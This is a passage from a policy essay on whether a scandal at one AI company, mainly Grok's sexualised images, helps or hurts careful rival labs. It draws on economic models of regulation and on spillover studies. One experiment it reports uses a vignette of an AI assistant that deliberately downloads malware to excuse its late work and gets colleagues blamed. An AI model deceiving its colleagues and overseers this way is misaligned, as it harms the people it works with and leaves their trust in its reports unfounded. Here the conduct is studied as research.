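Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and η is the percentage by which the fringe's output grows when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. A rule that adds 9 to the fringe's cost per customer raises the price by 4. The dominant firm gains if its own cost per customer rises by less than that. If ε is 3 instead, because customers can easily do without the product, the price rises by only 1.9.

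A careful lab could easily meet this condition. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless" to the firm that wants it, and a lab that already filters nude images of real people would pay almost nothing to comply with a rule requiring such a filter. Audits and reports do cost money, but roughly the same amount however many customers a company has, so a large lab can spread the cost over millions of people while a small one may have to close.

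Ronnen finds that a minimum standard lowers the safer firm's profit, but the rival in that model responds by improving its product, whereas Salop and Scheffman's fringe firms sell less or leave the market.

In the worked example, the narrow rule helped the careful lab because it took 30 in sales from the rival. If the rival instead adds a filter and keeps its customers, the lab pays 10 and gains no sales, and the scandal costs it 3 in expectation. A lab concerned only with profit would therefore want safeguards that are cheap for it and expensive for its competitors. It would have little reason to support a cheap filter that everyone could add, even if that filter benefited the public most.

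### Moral campaigners and profitable rules

Firms rarely win such rules by asking to raise their competitors' costs. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how moral campaigners can provide a better argument. Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to oppose the expensive ones, but some firms were afraid of losing them.

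The theory takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle argues that such coalitions succeed most often when the public is worried about a problem and the proposed solution moves money from one group to another. A scandal at an unrestricted AI company worries the public, and people who want to protect the victims may then support the same regulation as labs that want the company's customers.

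Regulators have their own reasons to favour simple, uniform rules, which Yandle points out leave them less room for mistakes and are easier to enforce. This makes a rule that covers every company more likely, but how hard it is for a careful lab to comply depends on what the rule makes uniform. Yandle's examples include petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions from every stack by the same percentage. If every AI company had to halve the number of abusive images its product made, a company with no filter could do so easily, while a lab that had already blocked nearly all of them would struggle to halve the few that remained. A rule setting the same maximum for every company would favour the careful lab.

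A large lab that supports a profitable safety rule has a motive like a bootlegger's. But the sellers of criminal chatbots and the hobbyists who alter open models are more like actual bootleggers, who ignored the law. If a broad rule made mainstream chatbots refuse more requests, some users would switch to these suppliers. A scandal at a mainstream competitor could then help the least restricted suppliers more than the careful labs.

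Such coalitions can also break up. Yandle notes that when technology changes, rules that once protected firms can trap them. This is a serious risk for a lab that backs a rule written around today's AI models. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the original theory "crude", and it is easier to apply after a law has passed than before. The theory explains why two groups might want the same rule, but not how much either contributed to getting it.

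### When a weak rule lowers safety

Lawmakers responding to a scandal may regulate the product in the news and overlook the company that made the model behind it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can make products less safe. Their model has two companies: a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

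1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds its model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist may make it safer still, and they sell the finished product.

If either company withdraws, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

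If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist can now contribute nothing to safety, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or give up the business. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to 0.005.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself, so a weaker rule within this range does more damage. A requirement of 0.38 lowers safety by nearly a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak minimum always backfires if it applies only to the specialist and both companies receive some of the revenue.

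A stronger minimum on the specialist, of 0.5 or more, cannot lower safety, and both companies do better if the regulator sets a minimum for each. If the generalist must bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then raise it to 1, each adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The companies would not reach this outcome by themselves because neither can rely on the other's promise. Once the generalist had added its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some firms may call for regulation because a law would make their agreements binding. A lab could want a safety rule because it would raise the lab's own profit, without wanting to harm any competitor.

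The model has no rival labs, so an unrestricted competitor matters only if it prompts regulators to set a rule. The model also assumes that buyers pay for safety and that the specialist can supply whatever the generalist leaves out. The second assumption is plausible for an image filter, but a company that builds a medical chatbot on a lab's model can't protect that model from theft.

### Trust in regulators

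Regulation could also help careful labs by reassuring customers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models regulators, users who decide whether to adopt AI, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. Suppose a user gains 1 from a safe product and loses 3 from an unsafe one. Users who cannot tell the two apart will adopt AI only if more than three quarters of developers are careful. With five developers of equal size, users would still adopt AI if one were careless, but if two were, they would avoid all five.

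In one version of the model, users know the regulators' reputation and trust AI only if that reputation is good. A careful lab might accept some regulatory costs in return for that trust, especially if it has no other way to prove its safety. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators, who can investigate either developers or regulators. Investigating developers should help users distinguish a careful lab from a careless one, while investigating regulators shows whether official approval is reliable. However, these models represent each group by its average behaviour, so they cannot show one lab gaining at another's expense.

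*Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as reduced monitoring, and warns that companies' incentives can lead them to shift growing risks onto users. If a lab gains trust because a competitor behaves badly, its customers may check its products less, which would make it easier for the lab to lower its standards.

### Do safety rules serve incumbents?

Critics of AI regulation argue that large labs support safety rules to protect themselves from competition. JD Vance, the US Vice President, argued this at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that the people demanding the most regulation often already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for a safety rule, he said, governments should ask "whether it's for the benefit of the incumbent". He also said that European data-protection law imposed endless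 compliance costs on smaller firms, and that some had blocked European users to avoid it. Imposing such costs on rivals is the mechanism in Salop and Scheffman's model.

Vance did not dismiss all concerns about safety. In a response titled *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought one plausible reading was that Vance wanted any safety regulation to be very light.

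Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, extended the charge, claiming that each large technology company's position on AI safety followed from its finances. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested billions in closed models, and Meta favoured open ones because it mainly wanted AI to improve its own apps. But Harrison is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in young companies that might have to bear the cost of new rules, so if financial interest discredits the large companies' arguments, it discredits Harrison's too.

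Research on regulatory capture gives a better reason for concern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says AI is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few of those companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they don't understand the technology turn to those companies for advice. Capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A lawmaker could sincerely come to see a risk the way the largest labs do, and write the rule that suits them.

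A rule can favour a company and still be right. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture as regulation directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups, so a benefit to a company isn't enough to show capture. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but that doesn't settle whether the laws reduced the harm from drinking. Salop and Scheffman conclude that raising costs and prices without increasing demand leaves customers and firms worse off in total, but that total excludes anyone else the product harms, such as the people whose photographs Grok altered. A ban on such images could raise prices, bring OpenAI more customers and still be worth having.

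The reply is weakest when lawmakers have only a lab's claim that a danger exists. It is stronger when the evidence comes from people who would gain nothing from the rule, such as the reporters who tested Grok on their own photographs.

How a lab responds to amendments can reveal why it supports a rule. Suppose lawmakers exempt small companies whose models are too weak to pose the danger in question, or pay for their audits. The public is as well protected as before, but the rule no longer burdens these competitors. A lab that then withdraws its support probably wanted the burden. A lab's support for a rule that would force it to change its own products is also informative, since that is a greater sacrifice than endorsing its existing practice.

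The best evidence of whether the rule is a good one comes after it takes effect, whatever the motives behind it. If small companies close and prices rise while the harm continues, the critics were probably right. If the harm falls and new companies keep entering the market, the rule has worked without protecting incumbents. A rule that reduces harm but also drives out competitors is harder to judge, because it favours the large labs and may still be justified. Lawmakers would then have to ask whether a less burdensome rule could have prevented as much harm.

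## Experiments on whether one AI's misconduct changes trust in others

The models of reputation assume that people generalise from one AI to others, and experiments can test whether they do and how strongly. Participants who read about one AI system that failed or misbehaved usually thought worse of other AI systems too. In some studies, they generalised much more from one AI to others than from one person to others. Experiments on protest groups, rather than AI, have found that a bad example can make a moderate alternative look better.

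### When an algorithm makes mistakes

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In the first, participants read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, as in the original story, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky.

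The average on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. Results were similar for social security payments in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in computing (5.30 versus 4.78).

Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see AI systems as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and assume its members are much the same. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms that do the same job as more alike than people who do it (5.60 versus 4.46). This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes between algorithms and people. But participants rated likeness after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not predict who generalised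 more.

The next study, with 403 people, is better evidence because the researchers varied how similar the systems seemed. They told some participants that the states used different contractors and the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". Without this statement, the second algorithm scored 5.28 and the second person 4.39. With it, the scores were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be chance. A lab might therefore limit contagion by explaining how its model differs from the one in the news. But the researchers were very blunt, even saying that it would be hard to put the algorithms in one group at all, and customers have more reason to doubt a lab that says this about its own model.

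Because everyone in these studies read about a failure, the results show how much more people generalise from algorithms than from people, but not how far opinion of other algorithms fell. Some participants may have expected algorithms to be worse at the job from the start. Longoni and colleagues reply that the gap between algorithms and people disappeared when participants read the statement about contractors, whereas a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted.

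Human oversight also removed the gap. In a study of 304 people, participants heard that an algorithm had failed in Michigan, then rated the chance that one Ohio might use would make mistakes. The average rating was 5.39 if the Ohio algorithm would decide alone and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision. The lower rating was close to the 4.60 that other participants gave a person after another person's failure. This is encouraging for labs because a company can describe this safeguard in one sentence. However, participants may have thought that a human check catches errors, and might have given the same answer without hearing about Michigan.

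In that study of 400 participants, people who were less comfortable with new technology generalised more from one algorithm to others. The tendency to generalise more from algorithms than from people was reliable only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort, where the average was 3.41. If the same is true of chatbots, distrust may spread less among a lab's customers than among voters who rarely use AI. But the computing workers in the earlier study also showed this tendency, so familiarity with technology does not fully prevent it.

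The effect extended to what people said they would do. Some parents read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, and others read the same story about a person. The first group was more reluctant to apply for benefits in their own state if it used an algorithm (3.97 against 2.93, where 7 means unlikely to apply). In another study, participants read that a police department's system for monitoring child abuse had failed. They then rated their trust in a different police department at 2.52 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. A business that adopts AI may therefore lose some of its customers' trust when AI fails elsewhere, so it has a reason to hesitate even if it trusts its supplier.

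### When an AI misbehaves deliberately

Scandals usually involve conduct that people consider wrong, rather than errors such as a miscalculated benefit. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on such conduct, with 720 and 684 participants. Participants read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a person for others.

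Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to, and how likely others of its kind were to do them. Unlike Longoni and colleagues, Manoli and colleagues included a version without misconduct, so they could measure the size of the spillover itself.

| Who participants rated (1 to 7, higher is worse) | After normal conduct | After misconduct | Change |
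|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| **Study 2** | | | |
| The AI, named Ezal | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| The human, named Ezal | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

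In Study 1, the rating of chatbots in general worsened by almost two thirds as much as the rating of the chatbot that had misbehaved. The rating of human assistants in general also worsened after one of them misbehaved, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Study 2 gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. Ratings of AIs still worsened, while the change for humans was indistinguishable from zero.

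Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as similar to one another, but they did not measure perceived similarity. Study 2 also differed from Study 1 in that the assistant had a name, the group was wider, and every participant rated both humans and AIs. Any of these differences could have removed the spillover to humans.

Another possible reason for the double standard is that people already know a great deal about humans, so they learn little from one more example of bad behavior. If so, the double standard need not be irrational, and it should shrink as people gain experience of AI. Participants did not start with a lower opinion of AIs, and even after the misconduct they rated AIs in general as less prone to immoral acts than humans in general.

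These figures may show both contrast and contagion. After normal conduct, participants rated the chatbot and chatbots in general about the same. After misconduct, they rated the chatbot 0.60 points worse than chatbots in general, and in Study 2 the gap between Ezal and other AIs was 1.56. Other AIs therefore looked better relative to the offender but worse than if there had been no misconduct, as in the belief-updating example. However, participants rated "chatbots in general" rather than a specific competitor, and they learned nothing about any other chatbot's conduct, so they had no particular reason to exempt one from their distrust.

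### Experience with actual AI systems

These experiments use vignettes, or short written scenarios, which are a weak substitute for using a product. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated ones. The researchers called this a "one bad apple" effect. The experiment supports Longoni and colleagues' results with evidence closer to real behaviour, though again the fault was poor performance, not misconduct.

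Interviews and written comments suggest that people differ in how far they generalise from a chatbot's errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports users' responses to questions about hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. After seeing an example, one participant felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me". Another wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT, and a third had gone back to ordinary web searches. The first reaction would hurt every lab, the second might help a rival of OpenAI, and the third takes a customer away from chatbots altogether. These are individual comments, so they do not show which reaction is most common.

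In several experiments from 2026, participants talked with an AI that was trying to mislead or persuade them, and also answered questions about their trust in AI generally. These experiments were designed for other purposes, however. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes manipulation, and both groups of participants talked to the same manipulative AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compares participants who received a warning with those who didn't. Neither comparison shows whether a manipulative AI affects trust differently from an honest one.

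*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked participants whether they "generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT". Because the question uses ChatGPT only as an example of AI in general, the answers cannot be used to tell whether trust moved from one lab to another. Manipulation also differs from a public scandal because the user may not notice it. Someone who has been misled has no reason to trust that AI less, let alone its competitors, until somebody exposes what happened.

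### When a bad example helps

The best experimental evidence for a contrast effect comes from research on "radical flanks", the groups within a protest movement that use more extreme methods than the rest. Activists have long disagreed about whether such groups make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement. Unrestricted AI companies raise a similar question, because the public may judge AI companies separately or as a group.

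Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. Support for the second group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about the extreme methods and 5.01 among the rest.

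The second experiment, on climate activism, had 1,656 participants. One group's use of extreme methods raised support for a moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100, and willingness to act on the moderate group's behalf from 48.9 to 53.1. Participants also saw the moderate group's methods as less radical, although its description had not changed. These effects did not depend on which political party participants supported.

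The gain in support was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The harm to AIs in general in Manoli and colleagues' second study works out at roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues asked about a specific group whose peaceful methods participants had just read about, while Manoli and colleagues asked about AIs without specifying which ones, so the figures don't show that contagion from AI is six times as strong as contrast. They do suggest that a lab should not expect a large gain in goodwill just because a competitor is worse.

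Simpson and colleagues also compared an extreme group with a moderate one, rather than with no other group. As in the pricing model, the moderate group might have done even better on its own.

The first group's actions affected opinions of the second group much more than its demands did. In the climate experiment, it made no significant difference whether the first group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year or a 15-year phase-out for cars and heating. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to actions because organisations write their stated aims to make a good impression. If AI companies are similar, xAI's promotion of Grok as edgy should by itself do little to improve opinions of its rivals. The altered photographs should do more, especially when people also learn that other chatbots refused to make them.

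The researchers acknowledge that their method favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. With more time between them, a bad impression of the first group might have carried over to the second. News reports sometimes make similar side-by-side comparisons, as when Reuters tested Grok and its competitors with the same kinds of request. But most people probably hear about a scandal without hearing how anyone else behaved.

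Signs of contagion appeared even in these favourable conditions. Participants in the climate experiment thought other people would support the moderate group more if the first group was extreme. After Simpson and colleagues adjusted for this belief, extreme methods reduced participants' own support. The overall gain may therefore have combined a larger benefit with a smaller harm.

Later experiments found a less consistent benefit. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 participants invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering, and 455 participants invented articles about an American campaign against fracking. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment, but in the fracking experiment it lowered support for the radicals instead, which improved the moderates' relative position without winning them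 supporters.

Extreme tactics may also harm the wider cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme methods lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm to general attitudes about animals or the climate. This disagreement matters for AI labs because they depend on the public's willingness to use and permit AI at all.

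### Why similarity decides the outcome

The same misconduct can lower or raise trust in another firm, partly depending on whether people group that firm with the offender. If they do, they treat the offence as evidence about the whole category, including the firm they are judging. If they see the firm as a different kind of company, they compare it with the offender, and it looks better.

*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on whether a scandal at one consumer brand affects opinions of its competitors. According to Longoni and colleagues' summary, a scandal spreads if either the brand or the feature involved is typical of the category. For example, a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat can lower opinions of Wendy's, because both chains are known for hamburgers.

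By this reasoning, different scandals at the same AI company could damage trust in its competitors by different amounts. Grok is a fairly typical chatbot that answers questions and makes pictures on request, but its "spicy mode" is unusual. Anger about that mode might stay with xAI, while a leak of private conversations would make people wonder whether other chatbots could leak theirs too. A criminal chatbot is even less typical, so its misconduct might affect trust in other chatbots less, unless the public learns that it is a mainstream model under another name.

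Competitors who fear contagion may want to publicly deny involvement. Roehm and Tybout found that a denial helps a competitor if the scandal has already spread to it, but can backfire if it has not, perhaps by suggesting a connection that customers had not made. A lab therefore takes some risk if it responds to each scandal at xAI by announcing that its own chatbot is safe, and would do better to find out first whether its customers are worried. Yu's *Alleviating Negative Spillover of a Brand-Harm Crisis* tested competitors' denials in three more experiments and found that their effect depended on how closely related the brands were.

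Besides similarity between products, how well known the company at fault was also affected how far distrust spread in the restaurant experiments. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* reports that participants who read about a food poisoning outbreak at a famous chain became reluctant to visit its direct competitor, but not lesser-known chains. Reading about an outbreak at a lesser-known chain made participants reluctant to visit both small and large competitors, and even Outback Steakhouse, a casual dining chain and therefore a different type of restaurant.

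One possible reason is that people who know little about a brand remember the story as being about restaurants. Similarly, most people have no opinion of a particular criminal chatbot or altered open model, so they may remember only that "AI" helped someone commit fraud. An obscure unrestricted product could then harm the big labs more than we would expect from such an atypical product. Grok, by contrast, is famous enough for the public to blame it by name.

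Blame also depends on whether people think a human or a machine caused the harm. In an additional study of 299 people, Longoni and colleagues described the same benefits scandal as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand, then asked how much participants expected another of the same kind to fail. The scores were 5.14 for the second algorithm, 4.46 for the second person and 4.21 for the second brand. Participants thought people had made the decisions in the brand's case, which may be why they generalised from it less.

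This gives careful labs an interest in how journalists describe a rival's scandal. Readers can blame xAI and its owner if the story is that the company's managers chose to allow sexualised images, but they may blame a technology that every lab sells if the story is that AI undressed someone in a photograph. It should be easier to keep the blame on the company when its product is openly unrestricted, because someone obviously chose to leave out the limits. It is harder when nobody intended the failure, including when it happens at a careful lab.

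People judge different AI systems differently. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated the morality of 14 AI entities and attributed more moral responsibility to those that seemed more able to think and act for themselves. But distinguishing a chatbot from a self-driving car is easier than distinguishing ChatGPT from Gemini. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* offers some evidence that the public also distinguishes between competing AI brands. Net trust in Gemini rose by six points in the United States over a year in which net trust in xAI fell by 5.5. A survey cannot show whether one change caused the other.

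### What written scenarios leave out

None of these experiments measures how misconduct at one named AI company changes trust in another. *Managing Spillover Crises in the Age of Generative AI* (Wang and Laufer, 2025) discusses how such crises can spread between organisations in the same sector, but it is advice for managers, not an experiment. Someone who has used Claude every day for a year may not abandon it because of something Grok did, whereas the invented assistant Ezal and "AIs in general" had no such history to protect them.

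The participants in these scenarios also spent no money and gave up nothing useful. Saying one might not apply for a benefit is easier than going without it. A programmer who thinks less of AI after a scandal may still renew a subscription that saves several hours a week, so a real fall in trust could have no effect on sales. It might affect politics more, since a respondent gives up very little by supporting a stricter law.

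The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts. Manoli and colleagues took their ratings in the same session as the story and suggest repeating them weeks or months later. Contrast and contagion could both fade as people forget, possibly at different rates, because people may remember that a chatbot did something terrible after forgetting which one. In that case, a lab would benefit from the comparison at first and suffer from the contagion later.

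The largest gap in this research concerns openly malicious products. The failed algorithms in Longoni and colleagues' studies were supposed to work, and Ezal was supposed to be a helpful assistant, whereas a chatbot sold for fraud works as advertised. People might learn little about other labs from its misconduct, as with the notoriously careless firm in the belief-updating example, or they might be alarmed to see what the technology can do without safeguards.

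A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about Grok's images, about those images and its competitors' refusals to make them, about a criminal chatbot, or about something unrelated to AI. Several weeks later, the researchers would let them choose between a subscription to ChatGPT or Gemini and a sum of money. If people who had read only about Grok took the money more often than those who had read about something unrelated, that would be contagion, and its effect could be measured in money. Comparing people who had also read about the refusals with those who had read about something unrelated would test whether knowing about the refusals is enough to turn the loss into a gain.

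## What happened to rivals after scandals in other industries

Unlike the experiments, field studies of real scandals can show whether customers stop buying. In most measured cases, the offending firm's rivals lost sales too. Rivals that avoided losses or gained sales were usually easy for customers or regulators to tell apart from the offender.

### Cars, toys and butter

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. They compared these brands with non-German ones, and also modelled which cars buyers treat as substitutes. In the model, some people who gave up on Volkswagen bought another German car, a contrast effect. But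 the other German brands lost more than they gained, because the scandal damaged the reputation of German cars in general and buyers moved away from diesel.

The main doubt is whether those brands were innocent. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions too. So some of the suspicion of Mercedes in 2015 may have been justified.

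Many toy manufacturers had recalled nothing when a wave of recalls hit their industry in 2007. American regulators announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all of the toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. The types of toy that a manufacturer had recalled did worse still, with sales about 30% lower after adjusting for other factors. In those types of toy, manufacturers without recalls therefore did better than those with recalls, but they still sold less than before.

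Parents had a sensible reason to generalise, because toy companies commonly made their toys in China. In a poll that October, 45% of American adults said they would avoid Chinese toys and 33% said they would buy fewer toys of any kind.

The study's weakness is its comparison with earlier years. Toys go in and out of fashion, so nobody knows how many would have sold at Christmas 2007 without the recalls. Freedman and colleagues point out that a general slump in spending is unlikely to explain the losses, because book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose 43%. The published version (Freedman and colleagues, 2012) again found large losses for manufacturers with no recalls.

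Large offenders also limited the damage. Manufacturers that had recalled one type of toy sold more of their other types than manufacturers with no recalls did. The manufacturers with recalls may have spent money rebuilding their reputation, or parents may not have known that the same company made both toys. A small firm with a clean record could not make up its losses this way.

The clearest example of a rival gaining comes from car recalls. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) followed online discussion of 48 car models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model tended to increase complaints about others, most strongly between brands from the same country. According to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms, rivals too* (2015), a Toyota recall produced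 negative talk about Honda and Nissan but reduced negative talk about Chrysler and raised Chrysler's sales and share value, at least temporarily.

Borah and Tellis tested whether changes in discussion came before changes in sales and share prices, using each brand's own past as the main comparison. This method can't rule out that some other event affected both. Chrysler was also the only American brand in the study, so its gain may have had more to do with Chrysler than with its nationality. The harm to the Japanese rivals was small. On average, talk about a competitor's recall cost an innocent firm $7.3 million in market value over six days, while these companies were worth tens of billions.

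A bigger brand's recall hurt a smaller rival more than the other way round. The restaurant experiments found the opposite, with trouble at an obscure chain spreading more widely than trouble at a famous one. Both results may be right if people who read a single story blame a famous brand specifically, but online discussion of the brand lasts so long that its smaller competitors come up too.

Sometimes a scandal barely hurts competitors. In *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall*, Mackalski and Belisle used a difference-in-differences model to study a 2003 recall of Land O'Lakes butter. The damage spread to the company's other products and, briefly, to supermarkets' own brands, but not to competing brands. This is a single case, and the study covers only the short term.

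A rival that tries to profit from a scandal also needs to be sure it doesn't share the fault. After Toyota recalled cars over their accelerator pedals, General Motors offered buyers incentives, which its marketing chief said would give them peace of mind. But some of GM's heavily advertised brands used the same pedal (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024). AI labs could make the same mistake, since many altered models derive from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

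### Illicit cartridges and legal vapes

All of these cases involved products from the legal market. The contaminated vaping cartridges that injured thousands of Americans in 2019 are the closest equivalent to a criminal chatbot. Illegal manufacturers had added vitamin E acetate, an oily thickener, to vaping liquid containing THC, the main psychoactive component of marijuana. By February 2020, hospitals had reported 2,807 cases of lung injury, including 68 deaths.

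The evidence against the additive was strong. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Product, Substance-Use, and Demographic Characteristics of Hospitalized Patients* that researchers found the additive in lung fluid from 94% of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. Most patients got their THC products from friends, dealers or other informal sources. Legal nicotine vapes used a water-based liquid and did not contain the additive. However, 14% of patients said they had vaped only nicotine, and in *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak* the CDC could not rule out other chemicals in some cases.

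Most people did not learn which product was to blame. The CDC named the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury" and at times warned people against all e-cigarettes. Jin, Kenkel and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,442 adults from households that bought cigarettes or vapes for *Misinformation, Consumer Risk Perceptions, and Markets*. In May 2020, 83% had heard something about the injuries, but only 15% had heard that the cases were mainly linked to THC. Twice as many had heard that all vaping products were responsible. Two thirds of news articles about the outbreak mentioned THC, though often only in the second half.

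Opinion of legal vapes fell sharply after the outbreak. In a national survey, the share of Americans who thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than cigarettes rose by about 15 percentage points between 2019 and 2020. Most experts believe cigarettes are more harmful. The share had already been rising by more than two points a year, and by October 2021 it was back to roughly that trend. The outbreak's own effect on these beliefs had therefore faded after about two years, although opinion of vapes was still worse than before.

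People who knew the cause reacted less. In Jin and colleagues' survey, respondents who had heard about the hospitalisations and deaths were 7.4 points more likely to think vapes were more harmful than cigarettes. Those who had heard about the link to THC were 6.2 points less likely to think so, which almost cancels the first difference. These are correlations, and people who followed the news closely may have differed in other ways. But they fit Longoni and colleagues' finding that people stopped generalising from one algorithm to another once they heard that the two had little in common.

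Beliefs about the harms of vaping also spread to countries that had almost no injuries. *Exposure to negative news stories about vaping and harm perceptions of vaping* reports surveys of 63,380 young people, and the full paper gives injury counts by country.

| Country | Reported injuries | Had seen negative news about vaping, 2017 → early 2020 | Knew vaping is less harmful than smoking, 2017 → early 2020 |
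|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,807 | 18.0% → 64.6% | 61.3% → 34.0% |
| Canada | 20 | 16.7% → 56.9% | 66.3% → 43.3% |
| England | 2 possible (whole UK) | 12.6% → 34.2% | 77.3% → 62.2% |

The decline began before the outbreak, so the outbreak does not explain all of it, but it sped up in all three countries during and just after the outbreak. Canada had fewer than 1% as many cases as the United States, but its fall in accurate beliefs was more than four fifths as large. People's beliefs seem to have depended on how much they heard about the injuries, rather than on how close they were to them. In England, Tattan-Birch, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm*, noted that news reports often failed to distinguish THC vapes from nicotine ones.

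Weekly sales of legal vapes reached $89 million in mid-August 2019, 39% more than at the start of the year, and then fell by 15% within about a month. Jin and colleagues estimated the effect of the outbreak in two ways. They calculated that the change in people's beliefs about harm would cut vaping by 24%, based on how strongly those beliefs were related to whether people vaped. They also compared actual sales with the earlier trend, allowing for other policy changes, and found a drop of 24% to 36%. Their overall estimate is a drop of about 30%.

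*Changes in Sales of E-Cigarettes, Cigarettes, and Nicotine Replacement Therapy Products* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar turning point. E-cigarette sales rose by 3.5% a month before the outbreak and fell by 3.1% a month during it. They fell by 4.2% a month in the states with the most injuries and by 3.2% even in those with the fewest, which again suggests people were reacting to national news.

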